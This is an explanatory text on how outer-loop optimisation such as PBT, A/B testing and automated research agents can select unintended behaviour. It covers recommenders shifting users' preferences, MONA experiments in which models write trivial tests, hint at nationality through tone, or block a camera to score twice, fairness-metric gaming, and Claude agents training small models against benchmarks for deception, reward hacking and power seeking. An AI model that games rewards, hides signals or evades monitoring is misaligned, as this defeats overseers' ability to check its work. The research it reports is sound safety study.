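Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, but lowers its reward on the next step by 1. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The designers want a *myopic* learner, which optimises only the current step's reward, so the correct behaviour in this test is to defect. A myopic learner has no incentive to influence its later inputs, because that could improve only later rewards.

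The learner has a single parameter, θ, which sets its probability p of defecting. It trains with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and a discount factor of zero, so later rewards don't count. The average update to θ is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (reward for defecting − reward for cooperating) = ½p(1 − p).

The result is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so training always pushes the learner towards defecting. The previous action changes both rewards by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference.

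PBT adjusts the learning rate and scores each learner by its reward on the last step of an *interval*, the number of training steps between rounds of copying. If p has been steady, the previous action was a cooperation with probability 1 − p, and the expected score is

(1 − p) − ½(1 − p) − ½ = −½p.

A learner that defects 90% of the time therefore scores −0.45 on average, and one that defects 10% of the time scores −0.05. PBT copies the second learner, even though gradient descent pushes both towards defection. Gradient descent compares two actions that follow the same previous action, while PBT compares learners whose previous actions differed.

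The length of the interval can determine whether PBT replaces or copies a learner that cooperates. Suppose one learner in a population of steady defectors starts to cooperate. On the first step it earns −1 while the others earn −1/2, so PBT would replace it if the interval were one step. On the second step it earns 0 and the others still earn −1/2, so PBT would copy it if the interval were two steps.

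### How often learners cooperated

Learners almost never settled on cooperation without an outer loop, but they often did with PBT when the population was large and the interval between PBT steps was short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to include a few unusually cooperative learners for PBT to copy. A shorter interval lets PBT copy them more often, before gradient descent has made them defect. PBT might also favour low learning rates here, since a cooperative learner that learns slowly stays cooperative for longer.

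Cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step, which is surprising given the example of the lone cooperator. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, and another learner copies it. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 and the original earns −1/2. If we continue the example by the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2, the remaining cooperators earn 0, and PBT soon turns the defectors back into cooperators. So once cooperation is common, selection can preserve it even with an interval of one step.

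Krueger and colleagues ran two controls to separate the two explanations. The first replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over each interval. Learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. This suggests that a longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive, even without PBT's copying.

The second control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero, each estimate was the average reward that had followed that action. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

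This happens because the learner's recent actions affect its average reward for each action. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection usually earns 1/2, which slowly raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly. Every defection after the first earns −1/2, so the average for defecting falls quickly and the learner goes back to cooperating.

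In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, 10 failed in this way. Even these failures required the learner to start as if it had just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result is weak evidence about how often Q-learning would fail in practice, but it shows that a discount factor of zero can't guarantee myopic behaviour.

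A second test found the same effect of PBT in supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the error on the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error, so it lowers the total if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent kept the prediction near zero, while PBT with a large population often raised it. The paper labels the two numbers inconsistently. In its introduction, a high prediction for the first number reduces the variance of the second, but in section 7.1 it is the other way round.

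### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

In the cooperation test, a learner's reward then depends on what the copy's previous occupant did:

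reward = (1 if the previous occupant cooperated) − ½(1 if the learner cooperates) − ½.

Cooperating now reduces the learner's reward by 1/2 and adds 1 to the reward of the learner that arrives next. PBT selects by relative performance, so it favours defectors, as gradient descent does. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT, and it stopped the Q-learning failures completely.

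The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Luck may be part of the reason, because a learner's own action changes its score by 1/2, while the previous occupant's action changes it by 1. In a small population that copies after every step, a cooperator that happens to follow another cooperator can easily outscore a defector that follows a defector.

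### A simulated news site

Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' more realistic experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article. That type of user then becomes more or less likely to visit, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in that kind of article grows.

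The recommender is a small network that learns to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 independent recommenders with 20 trained under PBT, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Their simplified PBT copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps but did not change hyperparameters.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed sooner and by more, and the mix of users changed faster. In a typical run, a single type of user made up almost the entire audience after a few hundred steps.

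Since the PBT recommenders were also more accurate, Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. PBT caused less change than independent training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders respond to the incentive. That may be right, but a uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the change. A comparison at equal accuracy therefore can't fully separate better prediction from a more predictable audience.

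Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so the experiment shows only that PBT can increase the change. The general pattern also appeared only when the initial mix of users was fairly even and their visiting habits changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping made little difference to how much users changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. The 20 simulated sites start out the same but drift apart, so swapping soon moves a recommender that suits one audience to a different one. Real groups of users differ from the start, so the same problem would probably arise with them.

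### Recommenders that plan further ahead

In the news simulation, the incentive to change users came from the outer loop. A recommender trained directly for long-term engagement also has that incentive in the inner loop. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied such recommenders with simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see. They judged the chosen items by three standards: the user's preferences at the time, the user's original preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preferences.

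| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy, but its choices had little or negative value by the other two standards. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Training on the sum of all three standards gave the highest sum, as expected, and lowered engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-horizon recommender.

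Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and they can't say whether real users would respond the same way. A company also couldn't observe its users' preferences directly, so it would need a model to infer them from clicks, and a recommender may learn to exploit that model's errors. When the researchers trained the ordinary long-horizon recommender on such a model, the model estimated the recommender's sum at 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. For the recommender trained on all three standards, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true value of 15.52.

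*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes firm limits instead of a penalty. It compares a user's expected preferences under a system with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the total shift and the shift in any single step. Someone still has to choose the baseline and find a way to measure preferences.

Platforms have good reasons to optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that optimising for immediate engagement can harm users' long-term value, and describes a system at Pinterest that uses signals from users' later activity. Engagement and retention both improved in online A/B tests, where different users get different versions of a system. But retention figures can't show whether people stayed because they found the site more useful or because it had changed what they wanted.

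A/B testing is also an outer loop. If a company runs several myopic recommenders for months and keeps the one with the highest retention, it is comparing audiences that the recommenders have already shaped, much as PBT did in the cooperation test.

A recommender can also prolong a change in user behaviour that it didn't start. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary platform campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The experiment doesn't show that anything selected the recommender for changing its users.

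### Limiting the horizon on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make agents myopic to prevent gaming that takes several steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns from all the rewards that follow an action. A MONA agent learns only from

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but should judge the action before seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer.

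In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded first for correct tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, because these made the second reward easy to get. The MONA model was trained with the same two rewards, but the second one didn't influence how it learned to write tests. It earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests that the researchers held back.

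A theorem in the paper states that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its present action. MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step, such as writing a program with the expected answers hard-coded.

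MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In another test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its summary. Nationality predicted the correct answer, and ordinary training taught the model to hint at it through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this when approval came from a judgement of the summary alone. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, the hints returned.

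In the third test, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data for this test and found that ordinary agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and MONA agents in none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with learned ones. In the best of these runs, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. The agent had barely learned to push boxes, so the runs provide little evidence about whether it would learn to cheat.

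MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct gaming by those systems.

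Krueger and colleagues' results suggest another risk. MONA's theorem concerns the objective that the agent trains on, and PBT can favour behaviour that this objective discourages. If engineers ran PBT on MONA agents in the camera test and selected them by total reward, an agent that happened to block the camera would score about twice as high as the others, and PBT would copy it. If PBT could also adjust the number of steps an agent looks ahead, which is a hyperparameter, it would probably raise it, because longer horizons made camera-blocking more common in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Selecting agents by approval instead of total reward should reduce both risks, as long as the approval doesn't depend on results.

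## Making fairness the target of the outer loop

Clicks and retention are poor measures of whether a recommender is good for its users, partly because nobody has defined "good" exactly. Researchers have defined fairness between groups much more exactly, probably more so than any other ethical criterion, which makes it a useful case for checking whether an outer loop can optimise such a criterion without gaming it.

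Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which applicants would repay a loan, and lends to the ones it approves. Three definitions of fairness are common:

- *Demographic parity*: the model approves the same share of each group.
- *Equal opportunity*: among applicants who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group.
- *Equalised odds*: the same holds among applicants who would repay and among those who would default, so both error rates are equal across groups.

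A model that approves everyone meets all three definitions, so the bank can't train for fairness alone. It can instead keep accuracy as the goal of the inner loop and make fairness the meta-objective.

### Sampling one group more often

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, do this by changing how often each group appears in training. Ordinary training tends to fit a large group better than a small one, for the same reason that a data filter can neglect rare languages. FairBatch repeats four steps:

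1. The inner loop trains the model for one pass through the data, at first drawing from each group in proportion to its size.
2. The outer loop measures the model's loss on each group. For equal opportunity, it counts only applicants who would repay.
3. It raises the sampling rate of the group with the higher loss by a fixed amount α, and lowers the other group's rate by the same amount.
4. Training continues at the new rates.

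For equal opportunity with two groups, A and B, the two-level problem is

choose λ to minimise |L_A(θ*(λ)) − L_B(θ*(λ))|, where θ*(λ) minimises λL_A + (c − λ)L_B + L_rest.

L_A and L_B are the losses on applicants from each group who would repay, and c is the share of all applicants who would repay. L_rest is the contribution of everyone else.

A model with one parameter shows what this does. Let L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ − 3)², and suppose that everyone would repay and 80% of applicants belong to group A. Training ends at θ* = 3 − 2λ. At the starting rate of λ = 0.8, θ is 1.4, and the losses are 0.08 for group A and 1.28 for group B. With α = 0.05, the outer loop lowers λ six times and stops at 0.5, where both losses are 0.5. Group B's loss has fallen by much more than group A's has risen, but the average loss over all applicants has risen from 0.32 to 0.5 because group A is larger.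 The meta-objective measures only the difference between the two losses, so losses of 0.5 for both groups score the same as losses of 0.1 for both.

Roh and colleagues prove that each update moves the sampling rate λ towards its best value by α, until λ is within α of that value. The proof covers only one sampling rate, requires conditions close to convexity, and assumes that training finishes between updates. Demographic parity and equalised odds need two rates. For these, FairBatch adjusts whichever rate affects the larger disparity, but it has no such guarantee.

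They tested FairBatch on artificial data and two real datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend. AdultCensus contains census records, and the model predicts who has a high income. In both, the groups were men and women. Disparity is the largest gap, in percentage points, between one group's rate and the overall rate. The table compares ordinary training with FairBatch on test data:

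| Data | Criterion | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Equal opportunity | 88.5% → 85.5% | 11.5 → 1.2 |
| COMPAS | Equal opportunity | 68.1% → 68.1% | 23.9 → 2.2 |
| AdultCensus | Equal opportunity | 84.5% → 84.4% | 5.4 → 1.1 |
| Artificial | Demographic parity | 88.5% → 79.4% | 25.7 → 4.0 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 68.1% → 68.1% | 19.2 → 3.6 |
| AdultCensus | Demographic parity | 84.5% → 82.3% | 12.5 → 1.0 |

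These are large reductions for a method that changes one line of the training code. Demographic parity reduced accuracy more than equal opportunity did on two of the three datasets. This is expected if the true rates differ between groups, because even a perfect predictor would then violate demographic parity.

The results were weaker on a harder task. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned an image model that predicts people's age group from photographs, the disparity in error rates between races fell only from 31.1 to 22.0 points. With many groups, their implementation compares each group only with the next one in a list. If neighbouring groups differ by at most 2 points, the first and last of five groups could still differ by 8. FairBatch also can't make up for missing data, because drawing the same few people more often adds no information about the rest of their group.

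### Which kind of equality?

An outer loop needs one fairness measure, or an agreed way of combining several, and the common measures conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Four numbers describe such a tool's performance on a group:

- the base rate p, the share of the group that reoffends;
- the precision PPV, the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend;
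- the miss rate FNR, the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk;
- the false positive rate FPR, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

Any three of these determine the fourth. In a group of n people, the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR)·p·n as high-risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)·n people who do not reoffend gives

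FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups: 80% of the people who get one reoffend. But people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as their counterparts in group B. If judges gave 24 months to high-risk defendants and 12 months to everyone else, non-reoffenders in group A would serve 1.8 months longer on average than those in group B. Equalising the false positive rates would require the precision or the miss rate to differ between the groups. The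 conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never labels a non-reoffender high-risk.

This was the centre of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score's precision was the same for both groups. Both findings can be correct because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data that Chouldechova analysed. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the formula gives black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. FairBatch's test on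 the COMPAS dataset balanced men and women, so it does not bear on the dispute about race.

The optimisation cannot determine which fairness measure is right, because that depends on what the prediction is for. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, and stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The base rates may also be misleading. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, the data will overstate how often that group reoffends, and an outer loop that equalises error rates will measure errors against that skewed data.

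### Limits that hold only in training

A model can satisfy the bank's chosen fairness measure on the training data and still violate it on new applicants. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) study this problem in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, for limits such as "approve each group at no less than 80% of the overall rate". A standard method adds a penalty to the loss for each broken limit and raises the penalty's weight until the model complies. If the same data are used to set both the model and the penalty weights, a large model can meet the limits by memorising those data.

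Cotter and colleagues treat the penalty weights as hyperparameters. The inner loop fits the model to one half of the data, and the outer loop adjusts the weights according to which fairness limits the model breaks on the other half. They prove that the gap between violations on this validation half and violations on new data then depends on the number of limits and the amount of validation data, but not on the size of the model. A network may have millions of parameters but only a handful of fairness limits, so the outer loop has far fewer numbers to fit than the inner loop. It can still overfit its validation data, as in any hyperparameter search.

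They compared this with using all the data for both purposes. The table gives the largest violation on test data in percentage points, averaged over 100 random splits. A negative number means the model met every limit by some margin.

| Dataset | No limits | One dataset | Two datasets | Test error, one → two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% → 19.9% |
| Business Entity Resolution | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% → 22.1% |
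| Adult | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% → 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% → 37.8% |

COMPAS shows most clearly why the second dataset helps. Without any limits, the network's violation was 4.6 points on test data but only 0.4 points on its training data, so penalties based on the training data had almost nothing to correct. Training with limits on a single dataset barely reduced the test violation, while the two-dataset method almost eliminated it.

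The trade-off was higher error on three of the four datasets, probably in part because the model learned from only half the data. On the fourth, Business Entity Resolution, the method did not help. The experiments used a simpler algorithm than the ones in the proofs, which need either strongly convex losses or a subroutine that always finds nearly the best parameters.

The proofs apply to a classifier that chooses at random among several trained models for each decision, so two identical applicants to a bank could get different answers, which the bank might also dislike.

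### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

A limit can also hold on new data for every group the designers listed and still fail people who belong to two of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which half the population is black and half white, and half of each are men. A classifier approves all the black men and all the white women, and nobody else:

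| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can meet demographic parity exactly for race and for sex while rejecting every black woman and every white man. An outer loop that measured only the acceptance rates for each race and each sex would not detect this. Kearns and colleagues call it *fairness gerrymandering*, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. They found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data, so it doesn't require bad intentions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from 2026, reports that common fairness methods often keep within their fairness limits for single attributes but still exceed them substantially for combinations of attributes.

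Listing every subgroup soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The designers also cannot demand equality for every possible subset of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the subgroups to those that a simple rule can pick out, and set up a game between two learners. The Learner looks for an accurate classifier, while the Auditor looks for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unequally. Each subgroup the Auditor finds adds a penalty to the Learner's loss.

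The Auditor resembles the adversary that chose mazes with high regret, and it has a similar weakness, since the guarantee depends on finding the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in general. They add that ordinary methods such as regression often solve such problems well enough in practice.

The experiment used Communities and Crime, a dataset describing 1,994 American communities. The classifier predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the Auditor could define subgroups by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always predicting low crime gives an error of about 30%. The game produced classifiers ranging from about 21% error with no measured unfairness to about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025.

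The second figure can be low even when a small subgroup has a large gap in false positive rates, because the measure multiplies the gap by the share of the data made up of that subgroup's low-crime communities. A subgroup with a share of 5% could have a gap of 50 percentage points and still score only 0.025. This weighting is statistically reasonable, because estimates for small subgroups are unreliable, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection. The results are also for the training data, so they don't show whether the fairness would carry over to other communities.

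### Searching for a pass

A team that trains many models and reports the best one can pass a fairness test by luck, just as the best result of a large tuning search is partly due to luck. Suppose a regulator requires the gap in approval rates between two groups of creditworthy applicants to be at most 1 point. A bank has 20 equally accurate models, each with a true gap of 5 points, and tests them on 500 applicants from each group. If the true approval rates are around 80%, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from sampling error. A single model then has about a 5% chance of passing. If the measurement errors were independent, at least one of the 20 would pass 63% of the time, and at least one of 100 would pass 99% of the time.

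This is called *D-hacking*, from the title of a 2024 paper by Black, Gillis and Hall that *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) cites. The bank may not intend to deceive anyone. Searching among equally accurate models for a fairer one is a good idea if the models differ in fairness, and a fresh test set would show whether they do.

A fresh test set doesn't help if the team chooses the measure after seeing the results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a team can report the measures on which its model looks fair and suppress the others. Because fairness measures conflict, almost any model will do well on some. The paper demonstrates two versions on real datasets, one that exploits choices within a single measure and one that switches between measures. It also says that neither side in the COMPAS dispute can be accused of doing this deliberately. The obvious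 defence is to fix the measure, the groups and the test data before training, and to report every model tested.

### An algorithm that can return nothing

The strongest guarantee in this area comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user writes a function g that is above zero whenever a model breaks a chosen limit, and picks a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm must satisfy

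Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. The probability is over datasets. If many banks each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of them would get a model that breaks the limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

Their algorithm for linear regression has three steps:

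1. It sets aside 80% of the data for a safety test.
2. It uses the other 20% to choose one candidate, the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the test.
3. It uses the test data to calculate an upper bound on how badly the candidate might break the limit. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the bank allows a gap of at most 5 points between two groups of creditworthy applicants. The bank pairs m tested applicants from one group with m from the other. Each pair contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the gap, so Hoeffding's inequality, also used for the spam filters, gives a margin of 2·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 pairs, the margin is 2.7 points, so a candidate passes if its measured gap is at most 2.3 points. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 8.6 points, so a candidate would fail even with a measured gap of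 zero. The bank needs about 2,950 pairs before any model can pass.

Because Hoeffding's inequality requires so much data, Thomas and colleagues also offer versions based on Student's t-test, which assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. With 1,000 pairs and approval rates of 80%, the t-test reduces the margin to about 3.5 points, so a model with a measured gap of 1.5 points would pass. They call these versions quasi-Seldonian because the assumption is reasonable but not strictly true.

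They used two of these versions to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a second experiment, the task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, without losing much accuracy. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition.

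A third experiment compared the safety test with an ordinary penalty. In simulations of type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm and a quasi-Seldonian one adjusted a patient's insulin doses, and both had an objective that penalised low blood sugar. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian one never did in 200 trials. It kept the original treatment until it had enough data, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

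The guarantee requires several things:

- The test examples are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as future cases.
- The algorithm doesn't use the test data to choose the candidate.
- The measured quantities have known limits, or the assumptions of the t-test hold closely enough.

The user also needs something acceptable to fall back on when the algorithm returns nothing, such as the doctor's original treatment.

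The second requirement is easy to break by accident. If the algorithm returns nothing, an engineer may change a setting and run it again on the same data, which turns the safety test into another validation score. After 20 attempts with δ = 0.05 each, the bound on the probability of accepting a bad model reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The bounds for separate limits also add up. With ten limits at 5% each, the probability of breaking at least one could be as high as 50%, so a user who needs them all to hold must set a smaller δ for each.

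The model itself can cause the first requirement to fail. A bank that starts lending to different people may attract different applicants, just as a recommender changes its audience. The test would then no longer describe the people who apply. The bank could repeat the test on recent applicants, but it wouldn't know whether those it rejected would have repaid.

The algorithm enforces only the limit it is given, even when every requirement holds. If the bank separately limits the gap between men and women and the gap between black and white applicants, the classifier that rejects every black woman passes with both measured gaps at zero. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address harmful behaviour that the user never considered.

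## Claude agents that search for training methods against safety benchmarks

The safety test for the bank's loan model needs a function that defines exactly when a model has broken a limit. Nobody has written such a function for honesty, but researchers have built benchmarks, sets of test cases with a scoring rule, for many kinds of bad behaviour in language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used these benchmarks as the meta-objective of an outer loop run by AI agents. The agents, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models to behave better, for example to lie less and resist manipulation. Unlike SEAL's outer loop, which could only reweight existing data, the agents could change the loss, the data and almost anything else about training.

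The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Its earlier title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the summary of one early version claimed that the methods preserved the models' general capability. The later version has a more cautious title and claims only that the methods "largely" preserved it.

### How the agents search

Each run targets one kind of failure in one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first survey the literature. Five Opus 4.8 agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop rising, and each repeats these steps:

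1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, and picks a training method to try.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method. It can't change this paper after seeing the result.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or training answers from the agent or a larger model. A second monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
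5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent shares the result with the others.

Without the ban on copying, an agent could write thousands of honest answers and train the small target model to imitate them, so the score would mostly reflect Claude's honesty. Most of the methods (74%) used answers from the target model itself. For example, the best method against deception took the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything.

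Because of the time limit, the search could miss a method that works better but takes longer. Agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, for example, because it needs more than half an hour on one GPU.

### A score that one benchmark can reduce to zero

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes:

c = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before).

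A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.75 of the gap. Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n). Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent gains nothing by improving two benchmarks if it makes no progress on the third.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. Suppose the third benchmark has 200 questions and the untrained model gets half of them right. One more correct answer closes 1% of the gap and raises the overall score from 0 to 0.19. Two runs of the same training method could easily differ by one answer, so a low positive score is weak evidence that a method works.

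### Results on ten failures

Chen and colleagues report these scores for the best method in each run:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 151 | 79% |
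| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 200 | 40% |
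| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

Each figure is the best of many noisy scores, so it is probably too high. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also chose the model with the most room to improve, so other models might gain less.

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, on which the agents never received a score. The top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The hidden benchmarks were fairly close to the visible ones, though, because Chen and colleagues required them to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For deception, the visible and hidden benchmarks all tested lying under pressure, so the result doesn't cover a model that lies because someone instructs it to. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used other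 games from a collection the agents had already optimised against.

For each failure, the researchers then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri played no part in choosing the methods, so this is the cleanest test in the study. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

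The winning method's benchmark results were a good guide to its audit scores for prompt injection, but not for deception. Against prompt injection, it lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, compared with 79% of the gap on the benchmarks. Against deception, it closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but only 28% in the audit, where the score fell from 7.5 to 5.7.

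Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on these two leaderboards. Against deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. Against prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, only 0.4 points worse than the winner. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score but did worse in the audit than the untrained model, at 8.1. Perhaps the benchmarks provided no further useful signal, or the small models couldn't get much safer in half an hour of training. Gains may also have continued too slowly for this test to detect, since it covered only four methods per failure.

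### Twenty-eight human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for training methods, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored each one. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the search took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

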